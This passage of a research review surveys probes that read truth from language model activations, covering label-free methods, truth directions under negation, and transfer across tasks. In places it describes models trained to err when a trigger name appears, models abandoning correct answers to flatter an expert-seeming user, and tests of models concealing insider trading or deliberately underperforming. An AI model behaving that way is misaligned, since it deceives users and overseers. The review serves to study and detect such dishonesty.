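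The second experiment replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, described as an expert. The methods' predictions then matched Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a direction that detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice would give the same result, so the methods may not have found a representation of what Alice thinks.

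In a third, subtler experiment, the prompt showed Alice answering questions about the topics of texts. She disliked capitalism, so she always answered wrongly when the topic was a company. She gave no opinion on the final text. Almost half of the CCS runs predicted the wrong answer she would have given about companies, but principal components mostly stayed accurate.

This can also happen without a planted feature. Schouten and Bloem examined COPA, a dataset where the task is to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The direction with the strongest contrast tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The direction with the second strongest contrast predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

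Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the features that behave like truth are few enough for researchers to list them all and pick out the right one. To predict text from the internet, a model benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of those sets of beliefs is roughly consistent, so adding more rules of logic to the loss would not exclude them.

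### Normalising within clusters

The theorem doesn't fully explain the "Banana" result. The word appears in both versions of a prompt, so a direction that merely detected it would score both versions alike and have a high loss. Laurito and colleagues suggest that models also represent combinations of features. Suppose one coordinate is 2 for prompts that contain "positive" and "Banana" or "negative" and "Shed", and −2 for the other two combinations. The two prompts in each pair then have opposite values, which is what CCS looks for. The usual normalisation does not remove this coordinate, because its average over all "positive" prompts is zero.

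Normalising the "Banana" prompts separately does remove this coordinate. Among those prompts, it is always 2 after "positive", so subtracting the average leaves 0. The difference between true and false answers remains as long as the group contains both good and bad reviews.

Laurito and colleagues find such groups automatically. They average the two activations in each pair, which should cancel out truth, and let a clustering algorithm sort the averages into groups. They then normalise each group separately before training the probe. The table shows their accuracies for Mistral-7B, an open model:

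| Distraction | Method | Usual normalisation | Within clusters | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | Principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

They also ran the company experiment on three other models and could not reproduce the failure: CCS was accurate with either normalisation. The problem may be less severe than the Chinchilla results suggest, at least for some models.

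Clustering does not help when the wording of the prompt changes what the probe finds. On a set of common claims, the principal component had an accuracy of 0.66 with a plain question and 0.79 when the prompt asked for careful, literal answers. Clustering changed neither figure. If a direction represented what the model knows regardless of how the question is worded, the instruction should have made little difference.

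### Models trained to err in context

Another way to test these methods is to train a model to give wrong answers and see whether a probe can still find the right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

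They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model only on easy questions, where it answers honestly. They measured the share of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour that each probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe AUROC − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53)

The floor of 0.53 comes from probes trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and the ceiling of 0.87 comes from probes trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts.

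| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs, with labels | 0.75 | – |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Principal component of pairs | 0.54 | 0.36 |

These results are encouraging for probing in general, because directions found in Alice's prompts still detected the correct answers in Bob's, even though the models had learned to answer wrongly for him. The label-free probes also rarely switched to tracking Bob's errors, which probes trained with labels sometimes did in late layers.

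But both methods did much worse when trained on all the questions. This undermines the main reason for doing without labels, which is that one can train on every question, including those nobody can answer. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the methods gain nothing directly from being unsupervised. The label-free methods also did badly when the questions to Mistral-7B were worded in many different ways. The share recovered was −0.01 for CCS and 0.06 for the principal component, compared with 0.83 for logistic regression with labels. Ending every prompt with the same question about whether the statement was correct reversed most of the loss.

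### Searching for labels instead of a direction

Some newer work looks for a consistent set of labels rather than a direction. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation, which scores a set of true/false labels as follows:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

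The method estimates the probability of a label by showing the model the other examples with their labels and asking it to label the remaining one. The constant α balances the two parts of the score. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, usually keeping changes that raise the score. The method then fine-tunes the model on the resulting labels.

| Task | CCS | Coherence search | Training on supplied labels |
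|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The new method has an advantage in this comparison partly because it retrains the model, while CCS only reads activations. The new method also fails when nothing leads the model to the intended concept. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing.

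Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues raise more serious doubts in a follow-up, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. They report that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA relied on the true labels. Two answers to a question could share a label only if they were both true or both false, so one obviously false answer could reveal the labels of the others. When the researchers ran the published code on the helpfulness task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

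They also found that much simpler methods do nearly as well. Showing the model a few examples with random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap between asking it directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. Using the model's own earlier answers as examples, after removing contradictions, recovered 83–100%. The examples seem to help largely by making the task clear. Shrivastava and colleagues also tried a probe inspired by the coherence search, which performed about as well as CCS. Both often performed nearly as well as probes trained with labels, which suggests that these benchmarks are too easy to separate good label-free methods from poor ones.

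### Harder tests

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026) tested CCS, principal components and several prompting methods under less favourable conditions and found that none was reliable.

Prominent distractions still interfered with most methods. When a character in the prompt randomly endorsed one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. On politicians' statements, nearly every method tracked political leaning better than the statements' accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. The exceptions combined many principal components.

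Unbalanced training data caused a different problem. As the two-coordinate example suggests, CCS and principal components did worse on maths when every training solution was correct. They did as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong, which Canavan and colleagues cannot fully explain. In a test of detecting malicious computer commands, at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, as they might be in practice, and no label-free method had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled "larger than" statements reached 0.87 on Llama-3.1-70B, but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version.

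The methods' confidence was also about as high on contested political claims as on maths problems with definite answers, so it would give a user little warning that a question had no factual answer.

Canavan and colleagues tried combining the CCS loss with labelled easy examples, and pooling many label-free probes. Both helped in some tests but not consistently. For now, labels on easy questions look like a better starting point than no labels, although they do not guarantee success on hard ones. The failures of label-free probes are also hard to notice. These probes are most useful where nobody has the right answers, which are needed to check whether a probe has found truth or some other prominent feature.

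## How many dimensions truth takes up

A probe that classifies affirmative statements well can fail completely once the statements contain "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a set of probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had designed, and tested them on LLaMA 30b, a model with 60 layers. The probes were small neural networks, not linear classifiers. Levinstein and Herrmann trained each one on six sets of statements, such as those about animals and inventions, and tested it on another set and on negated versions of that set. The table shows the accuracies:

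| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| 56 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 60 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so five of the six results on them are worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in affirmative statements. Alternatively, truth may take up more than one dimension, and a probe trained only on affirmative statements may find a poor mixture of those dimensions.

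### A general direction and a polarity direction

*Truth is Universal* develops this second explanation. It describes a plane in activation space that contains a general truth direction, t_G, and a direction t_P that separates true from false statements in opposite ways depending on polarity. As a formula:

activation = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of that kind, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The formula leaves out everything else that varies between statements.

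The failure on negated statements follows in three steps:

1. For affirmative statements, p = 1, so the average true activation minus the average false one is 2(t_G + t_P). A difference-of-means probe therefore uses the direction t_G + t_P.
2. For negated statements, p = −1, so the same difference is 2(t_G − t_P).
3. The gap between the probe's average scores for true and false negated statements is the dot product of the two:

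(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

The terms that contain both directions cancel, so the result holds whether or not t_G and t_P are at right angles. What matters is which of them is longer. Suppose t_G is (1, 0):

| t_P | Probe direction | Average score, true negated | Average score, false negated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (1, 2) | −3 | 3 | Reversed |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | Guessing |
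| (0, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0.75 | −0.75 | Correct |

In all three cases, the probe classifies affirmative statements correctly, so testing it on more of them would not reveal the problem.

The formula also shows that training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements isolates the general direction. If a fraction q of the training statements are negated, the difference of means is 2t_G + 2(1 − 2q)t_P, so the polarity direction drops out when q is one half. Adding a few negated statements makes little difference. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies to more than 16,000 affirmative ones, and accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 0.53 and 0.60. With q at about 0.03, the polarity term in a difference-of-means probe would still be 93% as large as with no negated statements. Their probes were neural networks, so the formula does not strictly apply,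 but the same imbalance probably limited their accuracy.

### How the two directions change through the layers

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements about cities:

| Layer | General direction | Polarity direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | larger | smaller, and falling |

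This fits their probe results well. Probes trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones backwards in the early layers, where the polarity direction dominates. The failure disappears in later layers as the general direction becomes dominant.

It also fits the rotation that Marks and Tegmark observed in LLaMA-2-13B, where the axes for plain and negated city statements went from opposite to aligned. If t_G and t_P are at right angles to each other, the cosine between the two axes is

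(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²) / (‖t_G‖² + ‖t_P‖²)

The cosine is close to −1 when the polarity direction is much longer, 0 when the two are equally long, and close to 1 when the general direction is much longer. If the shares of variance at layer 7 are proportional to the squared lengths, the cosine there is (0.10 − 0.38) / 0.48, or about −0.58.

The name "polarity direction" is slightly misleading. For statements like "Paris is in France", t_P marks whether the city and the country belong together, not simply whether the sentence contains "not". The product τp is 1 for both "Paris is in France" (true and affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false and negated), and it is −1 for both versions with "Japan". This matches the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark proposed.

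A similar reversal can occur without any negation. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false "larger than" statements separated along one axis in LLaMA-2-13B, and "smaller than" statements along nearly the same axis but in the opposite direction. One would expect this if the model mainly represented which number was bigger. In the 70-billion-parameter version, both kinds of statement separated in the same direction.

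In a small model, the polarity direction can dominate even halfway through the layers. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* tested Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 14 and found a cosine of −0.415 between the affirmative and negated truth directions. An axis computed from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, which is the sum of the affirmative and negated directions, had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements. The model therefore represented the truth of negated statements linearly, but the affirmative axis tended to rank the false ones above the true ones.

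The same study also looked for the strongest direction in pairs of true and false statements without using their polarity. At layer 15, this direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity direction and only 0.157 with the general one. So when data mix affirmative and negated statements, a search without labels may find the association between words before it finds truth.

### A property of truth or a stage of processing?

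*Truth is Universal* found the plane in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, and calls the finding universal. Poulis and colleagues dispute this. They reproduced the roughly equal shares at layer 12, the layer *Truth is Universal* analysed, but argue that the plane reflects "a stage of transition" in the model's processing. In their view, one direction matters much more than the other at layers 7 and 20.

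The two sides agree on the measurements at layer 12. A plane can appear in many models without appearing at every layer of any of them. Two research groups observed changes across layers in different Llama models, and these changes favour the view that the plane is a transitional stage. Two axes that point in exactly opposite directions lie on one line, as do two that point the same way, so truth in affirmative and negated statements takes up roughly one dimension in early layers, two during the transition, and one again if the transition finishes.

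Whether it does finish may depend on the model. Bao and colleagues blamed the model, not the probes, for the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann reported. Their negation test, mentioned earlier, covered six topics, and the table shows on how many of them the probes did better than guessing:

| Model | Topics |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
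| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

More capable models clearly did better. But Bao and colleagues read each model at only one layer, so they could not tell whether a model never separates truth from association or does so at a later layer. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where the two directions are about equally long for city statements. The formula predicts scores near chance at such a layer, so success on some topics and failure on others is not surprising.

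The results from LLaMA 30b are harder to explain as a temporary stage, because the probes failed in the last nine layers, where the transition should have been over. Perhaps the transition never finished in that older model, or the neural network probes overfitted to affirmative statements. Measuring t_G and t_P at every layer of a wide range of models would help to settle the question, but nobody has done this. The largest model Poulis and colleagues tested has 9 billion parameters.

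### Removing directions one at a time

Negation is only one property that might change the truth direction. To look for further dimensions without naming such a property in advance, researchers can remove one direction from the activations and see whether a new probe still finds truth in what remains. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) does this repeatedly:

1. Train a linear probe and scale its direction w to length 1.
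2. Replace every activation x with x − (w·x)w, which removes the part along w.
3. Train a new probe on the results. Its direction will be at right angles to w.
4. Repeat until new probes do no better than guessing, or until there are enough directions.

The number of successful INLP rounds can be larger than the number of dimensions that truth takes up. Suppose the average activation is (1, 1) for true statements and (−1, −1) for false ones, and random noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in the first coordinate and 0.4 in the second. The best linear probe relies more on the less noisy coordinate, so it uses the direction (4, 1). Removing that direction leaves only the line along (1, −4). On this line, true statements score −3 on average and false ones 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so a second probe is still 97% accurate. INLP therefore finds two accurate directions at right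 angles, although truth changes the activations along only one.

LEACE, the erasure method described earlier, avoids this by removing the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. In the example, removing (1, 1) leaves both groups with an average of zero, so no probe can do better than guessing. This difference lies along a single direction, so one removal is enough for any one set of statements.

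Truth can take up more than one dimension in this sense only when the statements are of several kinds. Erasing truth from each kind separately requires removing the difference between the means of that kind's true and false statements. The number of dimensions to remove is the rank of these differences taken together, which is at most the number of kinds, so at most two for affirmative and negated statements.

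### General and domain-specific directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* extends the idea from two kinds of statement to many. It proposes that models have some truth directions that work in every domain, others that work in only one, and others in between. The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and statements of five types:

- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides".
- Empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level".
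- Logical: statements about what follows from what.
- Fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor".
- Ethical: "I told the jury the correct information".

The researchers added several kinds of lying, such as a model changing its answer to agree with a user.

They then used a two-stage version of INLP. In the first stage, they trained probes on all the domains together and removed one direction after another. In the second, they trained probes on each domain alone, using what was left. Between the two, they also removed directions that only some domains share, so that the final directions would be more specific. In total, they extracted:

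| Shared by | Directions |
|---|---|
| All domains | 5 |
| Definitional, empirical, fictional and logical | 3 |
| Definitional, empirical and fictional | 6 |
| One domain only | 4 for each domain |

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on lies about insider trading. Each domain-specific direction was accurate in its own domain and close to chance in the others. This is good evidence that both kinds of direction exist, including specific ones that ordinary probing would not have isolated.

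The numbers in the table are much less informative because they depend on how long the researchers continued at each stage, and because INLP can find several accurate directions even when truth adds only one vector. The researchers acknowledge that INLP is not an ideal way to erase a concept, but they use it because it produces many accurate directions at right angles to one another.

Being at right angles does not make two directions independent sources of information. The study therefore compares directions with a different measure, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which takes into account how the activations actually vary:

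cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations, true and false together. The Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the scores that the two directions give to the same statements. In the example with noise, (4, 1) and (−1, 4) both give true statements higher scores. Their ordinary cosine is 0, but their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.89, so they mostly measure the same thing. The real activations in this study have 8,192 dimensions, but most of their variation lies in fewer than 100. For these activations, the Mahalanobis cosine predicts how well probes transfer between domains much better than the ordinary cosine does.

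A direction that separates true from false statements in many domains may not be a general representation of truth. Suppose three domains have separate truth directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The direction (1, 1, 1) then separates true from false statements in all three, although the model has no general representation of truth. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a probe trained on ten domains can easily find such a combination. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* suggests that its general directions may be combinations of domain-specific ones. A direction that also works in a domain left out of training is better evidence of a shared representation.

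The study's LEACE experiment shows more clearly what the domains have in common. The researchers erased truth information for one type of statement, then trained new probes on every domain. Probes could no longer classify the erased type. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly in their own domains, so none of them needed the erased information. But they transferred to only some of the other domains, and which ones depended on both the type erased and the type used for training. Erasing one type would have erased truth for every type if the domains shared a single truth direction and nothing else, and it would have left transfer between the others unchanged if they shared nothing.

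From these patterns, the researchers estimated how much of the truth signal each group of domains shares. They attributed the largest amounts to directions shared by three to six domains, and smaller amounts to a direction common to all domains or to directions found in only one.

### When a single axis falls short

The number of dimensions might also depend on what the model knows. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* examined this with pairs of affirmative sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." It subtracted the false activation from the true one in each pair and found the direction along which these differences were largest overall. As with the label-free methods, labels only decide which end of this axis means "true". The study compared the axis with a logistic regression probe trained on labels. The table gives the AUROCs for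 Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 16:

| Statements | Pairs | Single axis | Trained probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model could complete all the common facts correctly, but only 64 of 200 sampled CounterFact facts. The study concludes that truth is concentrated in one direction when the model knows a fact and more spread out when it does not. These figures are weak evidence for that, because the axis and the probe both do much worse on the less familiar facts, and the gap between them grows by only 0.011. Comparisons between models of the same family are stronger evidence, because the gap widens as the share of facts that the model cannot produce increases.

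A linear probe also scores activations along a single direction, so even a wide gap would not show that truth takes up more dimensions. The probe's advantage is that training can tilt its direction away from variation unrelated to truth. The study tried adding the second-strongest direction of the differences to the axis. This changed the AUROC from 0.938 to 0.931 on common facts and from 0.792 to 0.795 on CounterFact, so what the axis misses does not lie mainly in a second truth dimension. A simpler explanation is that the truth signal is weaker for unfamiliar facts, so other variation interferes with it more.

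The mixed dataset is better evidence that truth takes up several dimensions. The gap there is more than three times as wide, which the study attributes to different categories of fact having different truth axes, so that no single axis fits them all. The study computed a separate axis for each category in fourteen small models and compared the angles between them. Categories with similar axes in one model tended to have similar axes in the others. Agreement between models averaged 0.798 after correction for measurement noise, and it was positive for all 91 pairs of models. This pattern was absent at the embeddings, before the first layer. The differences between categories therefore arise as the models process the statements, and they are too consistent across models to be accidents of one model's training.

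## Testing whether a truth direction carries over to new material

Different categories of fact have somewhat different truth axes, so a direction found on one kind of material may not work on another. A transfer score is easiest to interpret next to the score of a probe trained on the new material. Suppose a probe trained on city statements has an AUROC of 0.6 on sums. If a probe trained on sums scores 0.95, the model represents the truth of sums linearly and the city direction misses most of it. If a probe trained on sums also scores 0.6, linear probes can detect little about the truth of sums, and the city probe has done about as well as it could.

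Some researchers report directions that work across very different material, while others conclude that every task has its own.

### Evidence for broad transfer

In an early test, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than" statements), then tested them on statements about Spanish translations. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, every type of probe they tried exceeded 95% accuracy. The two datasets share almost no vocabulary, and Garg's wording-only classifier stays at chance on this transfer.

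Translations are an easy test, since even probes trained only on likelihood did well on them. Transfer from city statements and their negations to negated translations is more convincing, because the likely statements in that test set are usually false. In the 70B model, difference-of-means probes trained on the city statements and their negations did poorly overall, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

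Bao and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on simple statements and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". Every probe did better than chance on every topic, although "or" was harder than "and" for animals, chemical symbols and translations. The training data covered all the facts in the test sentences, so the results show transfer to a new logical form but not to new knowledge.

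Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) made a much broader attempt in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They first trained a logistic regression probe for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model on TruthfulQA alone. The probe was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA items but only 54% on eight other datasets, where asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 63% accuracy.

They then collected 49 datasets covering 17 types of task, and trained new probes on the 41 datasets from 14 of those types. The other eight datasets covered trivia questions, summaries and story endings. The table shows average accuracy on these eight, first with all three of their task types left out of training and then with examples from the same datasets included:

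| Method | Task types left out | Same datasets included |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 60.9% | 67.5% |
| Asking the model | 64.8% | 68.7% |
| Logistic regression | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| Difference of means | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 77.7% | 85.2% |

Training on varied tasks clearly helped. The number of examples mattered much less, since ten per dataset worked about as well as 800. The difference-of-means method reached 77.1% accuracy with Mistral-7B. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model it reached 73.9%, only slightly better than the 72.7% from asking the model.

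Liu and colleagues take these results as support for a universal direction, but accuracy was about 70%, where guessing gives 50%, so much of what separates true from false may still be specific to each task. Their probes read the outputs of selected attention heads from several layers, joined into one long vector, so they did not find a single direction in the residual stream. Probes on the residual stream were at least three percentage points less accurate. GPT-4 also wrote the false answers for many of the datasets, so a probe could do well on a new task partly by recognising machine-written text.

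*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also found that training on several datasets helps. Training on three datasets instead of TruthfulQA alone improved transfer to two unseen datasets, on science and common sense, by 23 to 42 percentage points in Qwen, Mistral and Llama models. The older GPT-2 models gained at most 5 points.

The same study found that probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, below chance, whereas a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The directions learned from the two datasets had a cosine similarity of only 0.08. These results are weaker evidence for separate truth directions than they appear, because the answers in HaluEval's question-answering set differ so much in length that a probe can score nearly 0.99 without detecting truth.

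### Evidence that each task has its own direction

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest case against a universal direction. The researchers had three models with up to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven datasets: three on general knowledge, two on mathematics, one on reading comprehension and one on biology. Another language model judged whether each answer was right, and the researchers tested whether a probe could predict that judgment from the answering model's activation at the end of the answer.

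Probes trained on one general-knowledge dataset worked on the other general-knowledge datasets. Most other transfers failed, and transfer to and from the biology and maths datasets was particularly poor. When Azizian and colleagues limited the probes to a few of the 3,584 numbers in each activation, most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of their chosen numbers.

A probe trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. So did the best weighted combination of the six separate directions. A more complex classifier, made of 16 small neural networks, was no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

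Transfer failures also make it hard to set a threshold for practical use. Azizian and colleagues wanted probes to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% on average, but 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. A much more cautious way of choosing the threshold reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then recognised only 24% of correct answers.

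These results do not directly contradict those of Marks and Tegmark, who gave the model statements that it could easily classify as true or false. Azizian and colleagues instead probed the model's own answers. When an answer is wrong, the model often lacks the information needed to get it right, so its activations may contain no sign that the answer is false. A successful probe may therefore rely on signs of uncertainty, which could well differ between recalling a name and solving an equation. Poulis and colleagues also treat the correctness of inputs and of outputs as separate research questions.

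The claim that the directions are perpendicular is also weaker than the title suggests. Azizian and colleagues describe cosines below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but in 3,584 dimensions two random directions rarely have a cosine above 0.05. When they trained one probe on all seven datasets, it did only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes. A single direction can therefore serve all these tasks if the training data include them, but training on only some of the tasks doesn't find a direction that works for the rest.

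Armstrong and colleagues report a similar pattern in smaller models. They computed directions for correct answers to school science questions, biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, and TruthfulQA. In Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, every pair of directions was nearly perpendicular, with a cosine between −0.15 and 0.15. The science direction failed on TruthfulQA, which they attribute to the angle between the two. But the angle alone can't explain which transfers fail, because the science direction was also nearly perpendicular to the biology one and still beat the model's own probabilities by 6 to 20 percentage points on related MMLU subjects.

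### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (February 2026) tried to reconcile these findings by testing many kinds of truth on one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its datasets of definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements have about 1,200 items each, half of them true. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the true statements and made the false ones by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. The researchers presented each statement as the model's reply to "Please tell me a fact." In the ethical dataset, the prompt describes an action and the reply calls it wrong or not wrong.

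They also built a dataset of flattering lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question on science, medicine or mathematics, and record its answer.
2. Ask again, this time as a user with an impressive biography who states a different answer. ("I have a PhD in Mathematics from Berkeley.")
3. If the model switches to the user's answer, count the reply as a lie.
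4. Pair the lie with an honest reply to the same question, in which the same user prefers the model's original answer and the model gives it.

The model agrees with the user in both replies of a pair, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement. The model switched answers only 8.5% of the time.

Another dataset separates factual truth from what the user expects. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and the reply is either true or false. The researchers count a *true* reply as the lie because the user asked for falsehoods, and they call this expectation-inverted lying.

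Within each dataset, probes had an AUROC above 0.95. Transfer between datasets varied much more:

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Empirical | 0.99 |
| Any one of the five kinds of truth | Flattering or expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| Flattering lies | Definitional | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| All datasets together | Each dataset | close to the best specialised probe |

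Probes transferred well among all five kinds of truth, even those as different as facts about fictional characters and moral judgements. They also worked on some existing tests of deception, in which models conceal insider trading, deliberately underperform or play a dishonest role.

The expectation-inverted probe may have learned to detect falsehood, which would explain its score of 0.28. The replies labelled honest in its training data were the false ones, so such a probe would rank false statements above true ones elsewhere. This one did so 72% of the time.

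The joint probe succeeded by scoring true statements higher than false ones in the ordinary datasets and lower in the expectation-inverted one. A direction that tracked only factual truth could not do both, so the probe must also be sensitive to context.

### Why failed transfer leaves room for a general direction

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that an AUROC of 0.55 does not rule out a truth direction common to facts and flattering lies, because the probe may have missed it.

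For example, suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for every honest reply and −1 for every dishonest one, whatever the subject. For plain facts, the second coordinate is also 3 for honest replies and −3 for dishonest ones. The difference of means for plain facts then points along (1, 3), so the probe relies mostly on the second coordinate.

Now suppose that among replies to an opinionated user, the second coordinate is unrelated to honesty and varies with a standard deviation of 5. On the probe's scale, honest and dishonest replies differ by only 2 on average, while this unrelated variation has a standard deviation of 15. The AUROC is about 0.54, barely better than guessing. But the direction (1, 0) separates honest from dishonest replies perfectly in both datasets. Training the first probe did not favor this direction because both coordinates worked in its training data. Adding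 replies to opinionated users to that data would show that the second coordinate is unreliable.

This is probably why varied training data help so much. But a direction trained on varied data may be a sum of directions specific to particular kinds of material. Tests on kinds of material left out of training have given mixed results. Liu and colleagues found moderate transfer with 41 training datasets, while Azizian and colleagues found large drops with six. The difference may come from the number of datasets, but the two studies also used different models, probes and sources of wrong answers.

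### Comparing directions by the scores they give

Two probes can classify the same statements correctly even if their directions are very different. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, most pairs of probes had an ordinary cosine near zero, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. This happens because the ordinary cosine gives every dimension equal weight, even those along which the activations hardly vary. Two probes can differ greatly in such dimensions without this affecting their scores.

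The Mahalanobis, or covariance-weighted, cosine introduced earlier corrects for this. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes use the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is

(1 × 1 + 3 × (−3)) / (√10 × √10) = −8/10 = −0.8

To get the weighted version, multiply each product by the variance of its coordinate, and do the same inside the square roots:

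(100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 × (−3)) / (√109 × √109) = 91/109 ≈ 0.83

The 109 is 100 × 1² + 1 × 3². The directions are nearly opposite by the ordinary measure, but they score most activations similarly. The activation (10, 1) scores 13 with one probe and 7 with the other, and (−10, 1) scores −7 and −13. Both probes give the first coordinate the same weight, and it varies so much that it usually determines the result.

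Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC after transfer (an R² of 0.98), while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the R² was always at least 0.95 for the weighted cosine but fell as low as 0.01 for the ordinary cosine. Azizian and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.59 between the ordinary cosine and transfer, which corresponds to an R² of 0.35.

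This weakens the geometric argument for separate truth directions, because directions with low ordinary cosine similarity can still transfer extremely well. It does not affect the transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues measured.

The weighted cosine explains less than an R² of 0.98 might suggest. A high value means that the transferred probe gives much the same scores as a probe trained on the test dataset. The probe trained on the test dataset is nearly perfect, so the transferred probe will classify well too. Computing the weighted cosine also requires labels from the new dataset, and anyone who has those labels can test the transfer directly. The measure is mainly useful for showing when an apparently large angle between two directions doesn't matter.

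### How post-training affects transfer

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also compared chat models with the base models from which developers made them. The researchers trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on flattering lies:

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.59 |

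The probes detected flattering lies moderately well in the base models but only a little better than guessing in the chat models, even though probes trained on flattering lies still worked there. Post-training therefore seems to separate the model's representation of this kind of dishonesty from that of other falsehoods without erasing it. The effect was less robust in two Qwen models, where it appeared only with more strongly regularised probes.

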